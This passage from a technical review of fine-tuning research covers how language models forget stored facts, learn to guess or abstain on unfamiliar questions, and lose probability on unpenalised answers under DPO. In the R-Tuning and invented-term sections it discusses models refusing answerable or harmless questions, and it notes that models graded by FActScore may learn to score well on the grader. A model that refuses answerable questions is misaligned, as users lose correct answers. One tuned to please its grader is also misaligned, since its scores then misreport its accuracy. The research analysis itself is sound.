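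The new model learned slowly and did worst on the held-out facts when its teacher was the original model, before any fine-tuning, perhaps because the penalty also made the format harder to learn. Copies saved after more than one pass of fine-tuning had already started to lose old facts. A weaker penalty allowed more forgetting, while a penalty weight of 1.5 reduced forgetting but greatly delayed the learning of new facts.

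### How the model can learn a fact and stay close to the teacher

The two parts of the loss disagree about every unknown fact, because the teacher gives the correct answer a low probability. For a one-token answer $y$ and a temperature of 1, the distribution that minimises the total loss is a weighted average of the target and the teacher's prediction:

$$q = \frac{e_y + \lambda\,p^{\text{teacher}}}{1+\lambda}$$

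Here $e_y$ gives all its probability to the target. Suppose the teacher assigns probabilities of 60% to Italy, 30% to Spain and 10% to Greece as the location of the invented town of Bergadena, and the target in the training data is Greece. With $\lambda = 1$, the best compromise is 55% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 15% for Spain. At the temperature of 0.5 that Kaplan and colleagues used, the numerical solution is about 61% for Greece, 30% for Italy and 9% for Spain.

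Greece ranks first either way, so a model that picks its most likely answer has learned the fact. Standard fine-tuning would keep raising the probability of Greece towards 100%, and each further update could also affect similar names such as Milan. With the penalty, the probability stops rising earlier. When $\lambda$ is above 1, a teacher that assigns a very high probability to a wrong country can prevent the new answer from ranking first, which may be why the heavier penalty slowed learning.

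The calculation assumes that training can set the probabilities for each question independently, which real training can't do exactly. Still, it suggests a drawback that wouldn't show up in accuracy. A model that samples its answers at a temperature of 1 would put Bergadena in the wrong place about 39% of the time, but a test that checks only its most likely answer would count the fact as learned.

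The penalty only needs to cover the most likely tokens. In an experiment with 10,000 invented places, Kaplan and colleagues applied it to only the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position, about 0.05% of the vocabulary. Forgetting fell from about 10 points to about 3, the same as when the penalty covered the full vocabulary. When they chose the 76 tokens at random, forgetting stayed at about 10 points. This fits the interference account, since the model forgets a fact only after a wrong country overtakes the right one among the likely answers.

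### Updating only part of the model

A developer who wants to teach a model a format or style may not need to teach it new facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore froze different parts of the model and trained the rest on the same mixture. In a feed-forward layer, the "gate" and "up" matrices expand each token's representation and the "down" matrix compresses it again.

| Weights updated | New facts learned | Known training facts | Held-out known facts |
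|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward, "down" only | 8.6% | 95.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward, "gate" and "up" | 24.2% | 97.7% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All weights | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All weights, no unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the feed-forward layers gave almost the same result as training the whole model. This supports the suspicion, raised by the synthetic biography results, that these layers hold most of the changes that new facts require. Training only the attention layers taught the model the task with a small loss of accuracy on the known training questions.

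In this table, models that learned more new facts lost more old ones. Freezing seems to work for the same reason as early stopping and filtering, which is that it keeps the model from learning new facts, but it doesn't require a well-chosen stopping point or a sorted dataset. The relationship isn't exact. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the query matrices, one of the four parts of an attention layer, the model learned just 0.6% of the new facts but scored 90.1% on held-out facts, lower than when they updated the whole attention block.

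An appendix also contradicts the table, stating that only training a single part of the attention block prevents forgetting, while training the whole block doesn't. The published figures for the small model show the opposite, so a developer would need to test attention-only training on their own model before relying on it.

Keeping a model from learning new facts can also weaken some of its existing knowledge. Accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the model had produced only when sampling, started at about 15% to 17% and fell to 4% or 5% when the model trained on reliably known facts alone. Standard fine-tuning on the full mixture left it at about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that training only on easy facts may make weakly stored ones harder to retrieve.

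### Why limits on the weights did less

Self-distillation limits changes in what the model outputs. Older methods limit changes in its weights, and Kaplan and colleagues compared four of them:

- An L2 penalty adds the squared distance between the current weights and a saved copy to the loss.
- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) does the same but penalises changes more heavily in weights that an estimate marks as important for old knowledge.
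- Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that it adds to them.
- Weight decay pulls all weights towards zero.

| Method, at its best setting | Held-out known facts | New facts learned |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 penalty | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

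Stronger limits on weight changes helped little. A much stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model then learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference with their associative-memory model. In that model, learning that place $j$ is in country $a_j$ changes the weights by an amount of size

$$\|\Delta W_j\| = \eta\,\|u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\|\,\|k_j\|$$

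The formula contains the learning rate, the answer vectors and the new place's representation $k_j$, but not the representation of Milan or any other held-out place. A weight penalty is therefore the same for a change that affects the model's answers about Milan as for an equally large change that doesn't. Interference changes the scores of competing answers, and a penalty on output probabilities limits those scores directly.

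This argument is incomplete, because self-distillation doesn't compute its penalty on the held-out questions either, only on the training questions. Half of the training questions concern known facts, however, and any change to their answers raises the penalty, so they may act as stand-ins for the facts outside the training set. Applying the penalty to only the known or only the unknown questions would show which group provides the protection.

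The comparison also puts some of the older methods at a disadvantage. EWC needs data from the earlier task to judge which weights are important, but the pre-training data were unavailable, so the researchers used a sample of the known training facts instead. Weight decay pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their original values. At rank 16, the smaller of the two sizes tested, LoRA trains fewer weights than the attention layers contain, yet the model learned about 95% of the new facts. A shortage of trainable weights therefore probably does not explain why attention-only training learned so few.

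Lowering the learning rate also limits weight changes, and the associative-memory model predicts more forgetting at higher rates. Kaplan and colleagues compared several learning rates by how fast the model learned unknown facts and how many known facts it lost. The 15-point loss therefore occurred at a rate they had chosen partly to limit forgetting.

### A test on ordinary instructions

Short questions about countries and capitals are much tidier than most fine-tuning data, so Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses. They trained for five passes without sorting the examples, using the same self-distillation settings as before but lowering the learning rate to $3 \times 10^{-5}$.

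To measure forgetting, the researchers had a larger language model pick out examples that contained factual knowledge and turn them into short questions. They held out 1,000 of these questions and tracked the 229 that the original model could answer reliably. They measured instruction-following with AlpacaEval, in which a language model compares the tested model's response with a reference response. The score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins, with ties counting as half a win.

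| Training | AlpacaEval, after pass 4 | Held-out facts, after pass 5 | Change from the highest accuracy in any run | Change from the run's own start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% | – | – |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | 86.0% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

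Both remedies kept more facts than standard fine-tuning, and all three methods improved instruction-following. The differences between the methods are small. The gap between self-distillation and standard fine-tuning was 13 answers out of 229 questions. The AlpacaEval scores come from 200 instructions, and the same base model scored between 37.8% and 39.8% on repeated runs, so self-distillation's 1.8-point lead could easily be due to chance.

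Standard fine-tuning reached the highest accuracy of any run, 86.9%, after its third pass, then fell to 80.3% in the fourth. Stopping after three passes would have preserved at least as many facts as either remedy, without a teacher or frozen layers, though the AlpacaEval score at that point might have been lower. The remedies' main advantage here may be that they keep accuracy stable when a developer trains for too long.

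These results show no sign that self-distillation harms general ability, but they couldn't reveal most kinds of harm. AlpacaEval measures whether a judge prefers a response, not ability in mathematics, programming or long chains of reasoning, and the Alpaca experiment used one small model. The other models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. A penalty that keeps a model close to its teacher would also preserve the teacher's faults, including any tendency to answer questions without the relevant knowledge.

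### Training on the model's own responses

Another way to limit drift is on-policy training, in which a model learns from responses it generated itself. Reinforcement learning does this by raising the probability of responses that earn a reward. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared reinforcement learning with SFT on mathematics, science questions and the use of software tools. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and tracked its performance on six general benchmarks. As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning left the benchmark results nearly unchanged, whereas SFT lowered them substantially.

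The explanation concerns tasks with several acceptable answers. In a small experiment with handwritten digits, a network had to say whether a digit was even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even one. Suppose that for an image of a 4 the network gives 50% to "4", 20% to "2", 10% to "8" and 20% to odd digits. Keeping only the correct labels and rescaling them gives 62.5%, 25% and 12.5%. The KL divergence from the new distribution to the old one is $\log(1/0.8)$, or 0.22. Training on SFT data that always used the label "8" would also make the network correct, but the divergence would be $\log(1/0.1)$, or 2.30. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the correct solution with the smallest divergence.

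Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models on the new task. In the digit experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58%, which agrees with the weak results of the weight penalties. In the language models, the curve explained 71%. When the researchers chose SFT labels that kept the divergence as small as possible, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning. Keeping the drift in outputs small therefore seems to matter more for limiting forgetting than the training algorithm does.

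This advantage probably doesn't carry over to new facts. "Where is Bergadena?" has one correct answer, so reinforcement learning has no closer alternative to find. The model also has to produce the answer before it can earn a reward. If it gives the right country a probability of 0.1%, it needs 1,000 attempts on average to produce it once.

Divergence on the new task cannot fully explain forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues' model learned a million name-like places and a million identifiers equally well, so its outputs on the new questions must have changed a lot in both cases, yet it forgot far more when it learned the name-like places. Divergence may predict which training method causes less forgetting on a given dataset, but when the datasets differ, how similar the new facts are to old ones also matters.

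A related method avoids the problem of answers the model would never produce. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, use the same model as teacher and student. The teacher's prompt contains the question and an example answer or source text, while the student's contains only the question. The student generates a response, and training moves its probabilities for that response towards the teacher's. The new facts come from the teacher, which has them in its prompt, whereas Kaplan and colleagues use the teacher to preserve old behaviour and take the new facts from the training data.

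In a test on new knowledge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters of 2025, which it had never seen. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after SFT. On questions that depended on the articles indirectly, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% against 80%. The original model scored 91% and 100% when given the correct article. This approach leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't overwrite existing knowledge, but it needs a system that reliably finds the right article.

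Self-distillation used about 2.5 times as much computation as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and took four times as long. It depends on the model's ability to learn from its prompt. On science questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse than with SFT, while models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters did better by four and seven points, respectively. Some student models began their answers with phrases like "Based on the text", although they had been given no text to refer to.

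Shenfeld and colleagues report that self-distillation causes some forgetting, but much less than SFT. They trained models on skills such as tool use, then measured forgetting by the average score on six general benchmarks. This average tests capability more broadly than AlpacaEval but doesn't isolate known facts. They also trained a reasoning model, Olmo-3-7B-Think, on medical question data that contained no reasoning steps. SFT shortened its responses by nearly 30% and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, whereas training with the prompted teacher raised accuracy to 43.7%. Fine-tuning on short factual answers could therefore damage a reasoning model in ways that wouldn't show up in tests on small non-reasoning models.

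### Mixing in unrelated text

A developer can also change the data instead of the loss. In *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*, Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B on 2,000 unfamiliar facts until it could reproduce them all, then trained it on a second set of facts and retested it on the first. The facts were random pairs of strings or answers from two question sets, PopQA and TriviaQA.

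Their remedy adds random word sequences to the first stage and general text, like that used in pre-training, to the second. The table compares it with other methods by the share of facts from the first stage that the model still produced, averaged over three different sets of second-stage data. The replay figures come from separate runs.

| Method | Random strings | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
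| No remedy | 17.8% | 46.0% | 37.8% |
| Replaying 10% of the first facts | 41.6% | 64.8% | 57.8% |
| EWC | 27.3% | 52.1% | 48.9% |
| KL penalty | 17.5% | 40.7% | 38.9% |
| LoRA | 57.8% | 82.4% | 83.4% |
| Mixing in other text | 67.4% | 85.7% | 88.4% |

Mixing triples the amount of training data, since the researchers added two unrelated examples for each fact. It doesn't seem to prevent learning, as the models they checked still reproduced at least 95% of the second set of facts. Mixing in random words helped in the first stage but made forgetting worse in the second. The benefit varied between models. With Mistral-7B, which forgot less to begin with, mixing raised retention of the PopQA facts from 82.9% to 90.6% but lowered it for TriviaQA from 83.2% to 80.5%.

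The failure of the KL penalty appears to conflict with the success of self-distillation, but the choice of reference model may explain the difference. Chen and colleagues penalised departures from "the original reference model". If this was the model from before the first stage, it had never learned the facts the penalty was meant to protect, whereas Kaplan and colleagues' teacher already knew the held-out facts. LoRA also did much better in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison, perhaps because Chen and colleagues trained a randomly selected subset of parameters at each stage, so the second stage can leave many of the first stage's changes intact.

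Facts from a recent round of fine-tuning may also be more fragile than facts that appeared many times in pre-training. But Chen and colleagues did test facts that the original Llama and Mistral models had already learned, and found that adding general text to the second stage reduced forgetting of these too. Developers without access to the original training data may therefore be able to use ordinary web text instead.

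## How unfamiliar training examples teach a model to guess or to abstain

Methods that protect stored facts can't help with a question the model never had the answer to. False answers to such questions may instead come from training responses, whose writers often know more than the model does. By imitating these responses, the model may learn to answer confidently whether or not it has the fact. If so, developers should change the target response for unfamiliar questions, for example to "I don't know". The model may then decline questions it could have answered.

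### Schulman's argument

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out this account in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he compared a pre-trained model to a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. Fine-tuning teaches the model to turn the contents of this graph into answers. If a training example asks for the genre of Star Wars and the graph contains "sci-fi", the model learns to report what it knows. If an example asks for the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo and the graph doesn't contain "Solo", the model learns to answer without knowing, even though the target answer is correct.

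Schulman also described the converse problem, in which poorly matched training answers teach a model to withhold facts it has. Goldberg's post *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), which restates and extends the talk, gives the example of a model trained to copy the responses of OpenAI's GPT models. Because the two models know different facts, the copy learns to make up answers when the GPT model gives a fact the copy doesn't have. It may also learn to decline questions it could answer, if the GPT model lacked the fact. The right training answer depends on what the model being trained already knows, so writing the answers more carefully doesn't solve the problem.

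Goldberg argues that when a model doesn't know the answer to a training question, it may memorise the answer it is given, which he considers harmless but not very useful. If it generalises instead, he argues, it learns to make things up. Gekhman and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues have since shown that memorising also does harm, because models lose old facts as they fit new ones.

One reader of the post objected that the argument assumes a fixed knowledge graph. The reader argued that if fine-tuning updates all the weights, "Solo" enters the graph and the model is no longer guessing. That is true for this one question once the model has fitted it. But PaLM 2-M took many passes to fit its Unknown examples, and learning the title of one film doesn't teach the model the title of another.

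In OpenAI's InstructGPT study, models trained with SFT hallucinated less than the base models. But SFT could reduce false statements overall even if its unfamiliar examples add some. To isolate the effect of the unfamiliar examples, researchers have to change their targets and keep the rest of the training the same.

### Changing the targets of unfamiliar examples

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, ran this kind of experiment. They start from the observation that a model can reduce its loss on unfamiliar examples without learning any of the facts in them. It only has to learn which responses are common among those examples. If $s_i$ is the target of example $i$, the best single prediction for all of them is

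$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}} L(P, s_i)$$

Kang and colleagues call this an intelligent "blind guess", because it ignores the question. With the usual SFT loss, it matches how often each response appears among the unfamiliar examples. If the targets are the letters A to D in equal numbers, the blind guess gives each letter a probability of 25% and has a loss of $\log 4$, or 1.39. If the targets are half B and half C, the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. If every target is "I don't know", the loss is zero. They hypothesize that models learn this guess during fine-tuning and fall back on it when a new question is unfamiliar.

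They tested this with Llama 2 7B on short-answer questions from TriviaQA and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. To measure familiarity, they gave the pre-trained model each question along with a few solved examples. A TriviaQA question counted as unfamiliar if more than 6 of 12 sampled answers were wrong. An MMLU question counted as unfamiliar if the correct letter had a negative log-probability above 0.36, or a probability below about 70%. These categories are much broader than the Unknown category in SLiCK and include many facts that the model could sometimes produce.

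| Test | Targets of familiar examples | Targets of unfamiliar examples | Answers to the most unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | A to D equally | A to D equally | Close to an even spread over A to D |
| MMLU | A to D equally | Half B, half C | Close to half B, half C |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | Correct answers | Mostly wrong answers |
| TriviaQA | Correct answers | "I don't know" | Mostly "I don't know" |
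| TriviaQA | Correct answers, with "I don't know" at random | Correct answers, with "I don't know" at random | "I don't know" about as often as for familiar questions |

The training sets in the last two rows contained the same number of "I don't know" targets, but the model learned to decline selectively only when those targets were paired with unfamiliar questions. The models trained on the sets in the third and fourth rows both gave mostly correct answers to familiar questions.

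Since only the targets differed, they very probably caused the differences in behaviour. Kang and colleagues present these results as plots without percentages, so the size of the effect is hard to compare with other studies. The test questions also came from the same sources as the training questions, so the results don't show whether a habit learned on trivia carries over to, say, legal questions. The researchers acknowledge that their account covers entirely unfamiliar questions better than partly familiar ones. They found the same pattern with reinforcement learning, where the model learned to guess or decline depending on the reward for declining.

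### Reward models that err on the low side

Relabelling is harder for long responses. A biography may contain five facts the model knows and two it doesn't, so "I don't know" would be a poor target for the whole text. Kang and colleagues therefore used reinforcement learning with a reward model, a second model that learns to score responses. Responses gained 2 points for each true fact and lost 3 for each false one.

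A reward model has gaps in its knowledge too, and it also falls back on what it learned from unfamiliar examples. In testing, it rated unfamiliar claims as true if all the unfamiliar claims in its training data were true, and as false if they were all false. If it rates an invented date of birth as true, it rewards the invention, and training encourages more of them. Rating a correct date as false may remove a true detail from the biography, but it doesn't encourage the language model to make one up.

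To make a reward model conservative, Kang and colleagues trained it on responses generated by the same pre-trained model it was built from. Because both models have the same gaps in knowledge, the responses are mostly false on subjects unfamiliar to the reward model, so it learns to give unfamiliar claims low scores. The researchers compared it with a standard reward model trained on responses from GPT-3.5. A model with broader knowledge can supply true statements that the reward model cannot check, which recreates Schulman's problem in the scoring. Each reward model was trained on 10,000 responses per task, labeled using FActScore, an automated tool that splits a response into separate claims and checks them against retrieved text.

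The tasks were to write a biography of a named person and to describe the plot of a book or film. The table shows the average share of claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| Reinforcement learning, standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Reinforcement learning, conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

The gain didn't come from leaving out true facts, because the model trained with the conservative reward model gave at least as many true facts as the SFT model and about as many as the model trained with the standard reward model. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog and its owner, Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward model called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is vaguer but much closer to the truth.

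The comparison has two weaknesses. FActScore supplied the training labels and graded the results, so the models may have learned to score well on it as well as to be accurate. The conservative reward model was also trained on text very similar to the text it later scored, which could have made it more accurate for reasons unrelated to its low default scores. Relabelling the unfamiliar GPT-3.5 claims as false would show how much the low scores contribute.

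### R-Tuning and the cost of refusals

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for teaching models to express uncertainty. Before fine-tuning, the model answers every training question once. The researchers then add a phrase after the correct answer in the training data, either "I am sure" if the model answered correctly or "I am unsure" if it did not. They then fine-tune the model on this data in the usual way.

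A single attempt is a rough measure of whether a model knows a fact. If the model gets a question right half the time, the label depends on chance, and training may teach the model to express doubt about facts it could have produced. The main version of R-Tuning also keeps the correct answer in the "unsure" examples, so the model still trains on new facts and could lose old ones. A variant replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, and later work often uses the name R-Tuning for this variant. For example, *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applies it to models that can consult retrieved documents.

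Zhang and colleagues tested three models on questions that have no correct answer because they contradict common sense or mention invented concepts. The prompts for the baseline models explicitly allowed them to refuse. The figures below are unweighted averages over the three question sets.

| Model | Refusals before fine-tuning | After ordinary fine-tuning | After R-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 12% | 3% | 91% |
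| LLaMA-7B | 9% | 25% | 97% |
| LLaMA-13B | 19% | 7% | 97% |

The middle columns are a small test of Schulman's argument. Ordinary fine-tuning made two of the models less likely to refuse, as he would expect, but made LLaMA-7B more likely to do so. The effect of fine-tuning therefore seems to depend on the model as well as the data.

Refusal rates on unanswerable questions don't measure needless refusals, since a model that refused everything would score 100%. The study's main accuracy measure has a similar problem because it counts only the questions a model answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. After R-Tuning, it answers 30 and gets 27 right. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 90% and its false answers fall from 50 to 3, but users lose 23 correct answers.

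Zhang and colleagues also report average precision, which is highest when a model is more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. R-Tuning raised this score from 52% to 69% for LLaMA-13B on MMLU subjects included in training. R-Tuning lowered it from 78% to 75% for LLaMA-7B on unfamiliar subject areas of ParaRel, another set of factual questions. Average precision is calculated without a cut-off for refusing, so it can't show how many correct answers a user would lose to refusals.

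Relabelled data can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. Goldberg points out that reinforcement learning can't reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tries two versions of this preparation on medical questions. One makes "I don't know" the target for a random 30% of questions, and the other does so for questions selected by R-Tuning's method. The TriviaQA results suggest that the random labels would teach a model to say "I don't know" but not when to say it.

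### Training on terms that don't exist

R-Tuning requires testing which questions each model can answer correctly. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, avoid this step by using training questions about things that don't exist, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology". They checked that each invented term was absent from three search engines and a large body of training text. The target responses explain the real term in the question and say the invented one is unknown.

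The researchers fine-tuned the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B. They ran 400 pairs of training runs, varying the settings between pairs. The two runs in a pair differed only in that one replaced about 13% of the ordinary instruction data with the new examples. Another language model labelled the responses about invented terms, and its labels matched human labels for 97% of the 400 responses checked. The table shows the median changes in percentage points.

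| Measure | Llama, base | Llama, instruct | Gemma, base | Gemma, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct handling of invented terms | +0.19 | +1.15 | +24.95 | +25.91 |
| True claims (FActScore) | +0.39 | +0.86 | +0.69 | +0.61 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −0.26 | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.31 |
| Explicit refusals on real terms | +0.10 | +0.19 | +1.84 | +1.41 |
| Substantive answers on real terms | +1.55 | +1.36 | +2.33 | +0.87 |
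| Safety | −1.87 | −0.58 | −2.29 | −0.46 |

Needless refusals rose by less than 2 points in every version. Substantive answers also became more common, because the models ignored the real term less often. Losses in general knowledge were small and statistically significant in only two of the four versions. Safety fell significantly in the two base versions, probably because the new data taught models to be helpful when certain and contained no refusals of harmful requests.

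The benefits beyond invented terms were also small. The share of invented terms that Gemma handled correctly rose by about 25 points, but the share of true claims in its other writing rose by less than 1 point. Recognising a made-up technical term may be much easier than noticing that one doesn't know a real person's birthplace. Some of the behaviour did carry over. In one pair of biographies of the singer Liam Payne, both models wrongly called him an actor, but the control model went on to invent an acting career while the other stopped.

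Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the models store uncertainty separately from knowledge, because the internal directions for the two were almost at right angles. This is weak evidence, since random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also almost at right angles.

### Keeping training responses within the model's knowledge

*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) edits the training responses to match what the model can reliably generate, so that the model can leave out part of a response and keep the rest. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues) instead adds an abstention mechanism to the training objective.

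*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler et al., 2026) compares several ways of editing training responses, using Qwen 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B. The paper's method, Recall Rewrite, keeps a claim only if the base model can recall it consistently. It gave the largest gains in factual accuracy, improved refusals and largely preserved general ability. Becker and colleagues conclude that targets beyond the model's knowledge drive hallucination. The result supports this but doesn't show how it happens. Training on an unfamiliar claim could teach the model to guess, or it could damage the model's knowledge of other facts. Removing the claim would prevent both effects, so both explanations predict the improvement.

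### Guessing and forgetting as separate errors

Kaplan and colleagues argue against a purely behavioural explanation, because training on random identifiers caused almost no forgetting even though every example taught the model to answer an unfamiliar question.

This counts against the habit as a cause of forgetting, but not against the blind-guess account, because that account predicts a default answer only for unfamiliar questions and the experiment measured forgetting only on places the model knew well. According to Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, a 2025 study by Shen and colleagues found that standard fine-tuning degrades a model's ability to say "I don't know". Kaplan and colleagues note that the explanations are not mutually exclusive.

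The two errors may also overlap when a default meant for unfamiliar questions spreads to familiar ones. *PRISM* (2026) describes work by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts suppressed subject-specific cues. The models then gave generic, plausible answers even when they had the relevant fact.

A direct test could combine both designs. It would start from a model that already declines some questions, since a model that always answers has no refusals to lose. The researchers would then train copies on invented places, with either name-like strings or identifiers, and with either a country or "I don't know" as the target. Gekhman and colleagues used the same relabelling for the Unknown half of one of their training sets. Every set would also include known places with their correct countries. The identifiers shouldn't share a prefix such as "Loc_" that sets them apart.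 If both accounts are right, the results should look like this:

| Invented names | Target | Real places the model knows | Real places the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name-like | Country | More wrong countries | More wrong countries |
| Name-like | "I don't know" | Some needless refusals | More refusals |
| Identifiers | Country | Little change | More wrong countries |
| Identifiers | "I don't know" | Little change | More refusals |

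The third row is the most informative. If training on identifiers with countries left both columns unchanged, the habit would be much narrower than we would expect from Schulman's argument. In that case, the needless refusals in the second row would come from overlap between names, much as models that refused harmful requests also came to refuse harmless ones that sounded similar.

The researchers could also ask the model whether it knows each answer before it gives one. This would distinguish a model that says it doesn't know and then names a country anyway from one that wrongly says it does know. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026) found that standard training on new knowledge can severely damage a model's ability to judge whether it knows an answer.

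Testing the model after every pass through the training data would help further separate errors caused by guessing from those caused by forgetting. Blind guessing is easy to learn, so it should increase early in training, while forgetting should increase later, as the model fits individual facts. Early stopping would then protect what the model knows about Milan but would not prevent it from making up a country for a village it has never encountered.

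## Preference training and the loss of probability from unpenalised answers

Preference training raises the probability of preferred responses, as SFT does for its targets. It also lowers the probability of responses that a human or another model has rejected. Ren and Sutherland found that this can move probability from answers that nobody rejected to the answer that was already most likely, which they call the squeezing effect. The effect helps explain why models become overconfident and repeat themselves after preference training. There is limited evidence that it makes false statements more common, because the main study of factual accuracy under preference training suggests other causes.

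### The DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO) in 2023 as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which needs a separate reward model. DPO trains directly on prompts $x$ that each come with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. The loss for one pair is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

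Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The function $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant.

The expression in brackets measures how much the gap between the two log-probabilities has grown since the start of DPO. Initially, the model and its reference are identical, so the loss is $\log 2$, or 0.69. Suppose the preferred response's log-probability then falls from −100 to −110, while the rejected response's falls from −105 to −135. The gap has grown by 20, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss drops to 0.13, even though the preferred response is now less likely than before.

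Each training step pushes the probability of the preferred response up, as SFT would, and pushes the probability of the rejected response down with the same kind of update, but with its sign reversed. DPO multiplies both pushes by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a$ is the value of $\sigma$ for that pair. In the example, this factor shrinks from 0.05 to 0.012. The pushes therefore weaken as the model learns to separate the two responses, but they never stop.

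In the common "off-policy" form of DPO, the responses come from a fixed dataset rather than from the model being trained. *DPO-Shift* (2025) gives the example of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which several language models answered each prompt and GPT-4 chose the preferred and rejected responses. A rejected response may therefore be one the model being trained would almost never produce.

### How an unpenalised answer loses probability

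Suppose a model is asked for Mia Holdner's month of birth, which is April. It gives June a probability of 70%, April 20%, "I don't know" 9% and October 1%. One training step of size 1 against October lowers October's logit by 0.99 and raises every other answer's logit by that answer's own probability, so June's logit rises by 0.70 and April's by only 0.20. The table shows the resulting probabilities, and its last column shows the same step with June as the rejected answer.

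| Answer | Before | After pushing down October | After pushing down June |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| April (correct) | 20% | 14% | 28% |
| "I don't know" | 9% | 6% | 11% |
| October | 1% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

Pushing down October's probability also lowers April's by almost a third, although nothing penalised April. A second step of the same size would leave April at 8% and June at 89%. If all four answers instead start at 25%, pushing one of them down to 11% raises each of the others to about 30%.

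Ren analyses this effect for one-token answers in a model whose internal features stay fixed, so that training changes only the last layer. In this setting, two results are guaranteed:

- The rejected answer loses probability.
- The likeliest of the other answers gains probability.

The rest are trends, which can have exceptions:

- Likely answers tend to gain probability and unlikely ones tend to lose it.
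- If the model already gives most of its probability to one answer, all the others tend to lose.
- The effect tends to be stronger when the rejected answer was less likely to begin with.

A short calculation shows where the trends come from. If $p_r$ is the probability of the rejected answer and $\eta$ is the size of a small step, the log-probability of any other answer $i$ changes by about

$$\Delta \log p_i \approx \eta\,\Big(p_i + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

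The sum of squares is large when the model concentrates its probability on one answer. In the Holdner example it is 0.54, so after a small push against October, an answer gains probability only if it started above 0.53. Only June qualifies. When June is the rejected answer, $p_r$ is 0.70, which exceeds the sum of squares, so every other answer gains.

Squeezing raises the probability of the model's likeliest answer, whether true or false, so its effect on truthfulness depends on whether that answer is correct. Here the correct answer is April, and a model that samples its answers gives a false month 71% of the time before the training step against "October" and 80% after it. A model that always picks its likeliest answer gives "June" in both cases. If June had been correct, the same step would have made sampled answers more accurate. Squeezing can also make refusals rarer. In this example,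 "I don't know" lost a third of its probability even though it was not the rejected response.

### Why the preferred response doesn't cancel the effect

DPO always pushes the rejected answer down and the preferred answer up. If both pushes act on the same one-token choice with equal strength, their effects on the other answers' logits cancel, so those answers keep the same probabilities relative to one another. Ren acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the squeezing he observed in practice.

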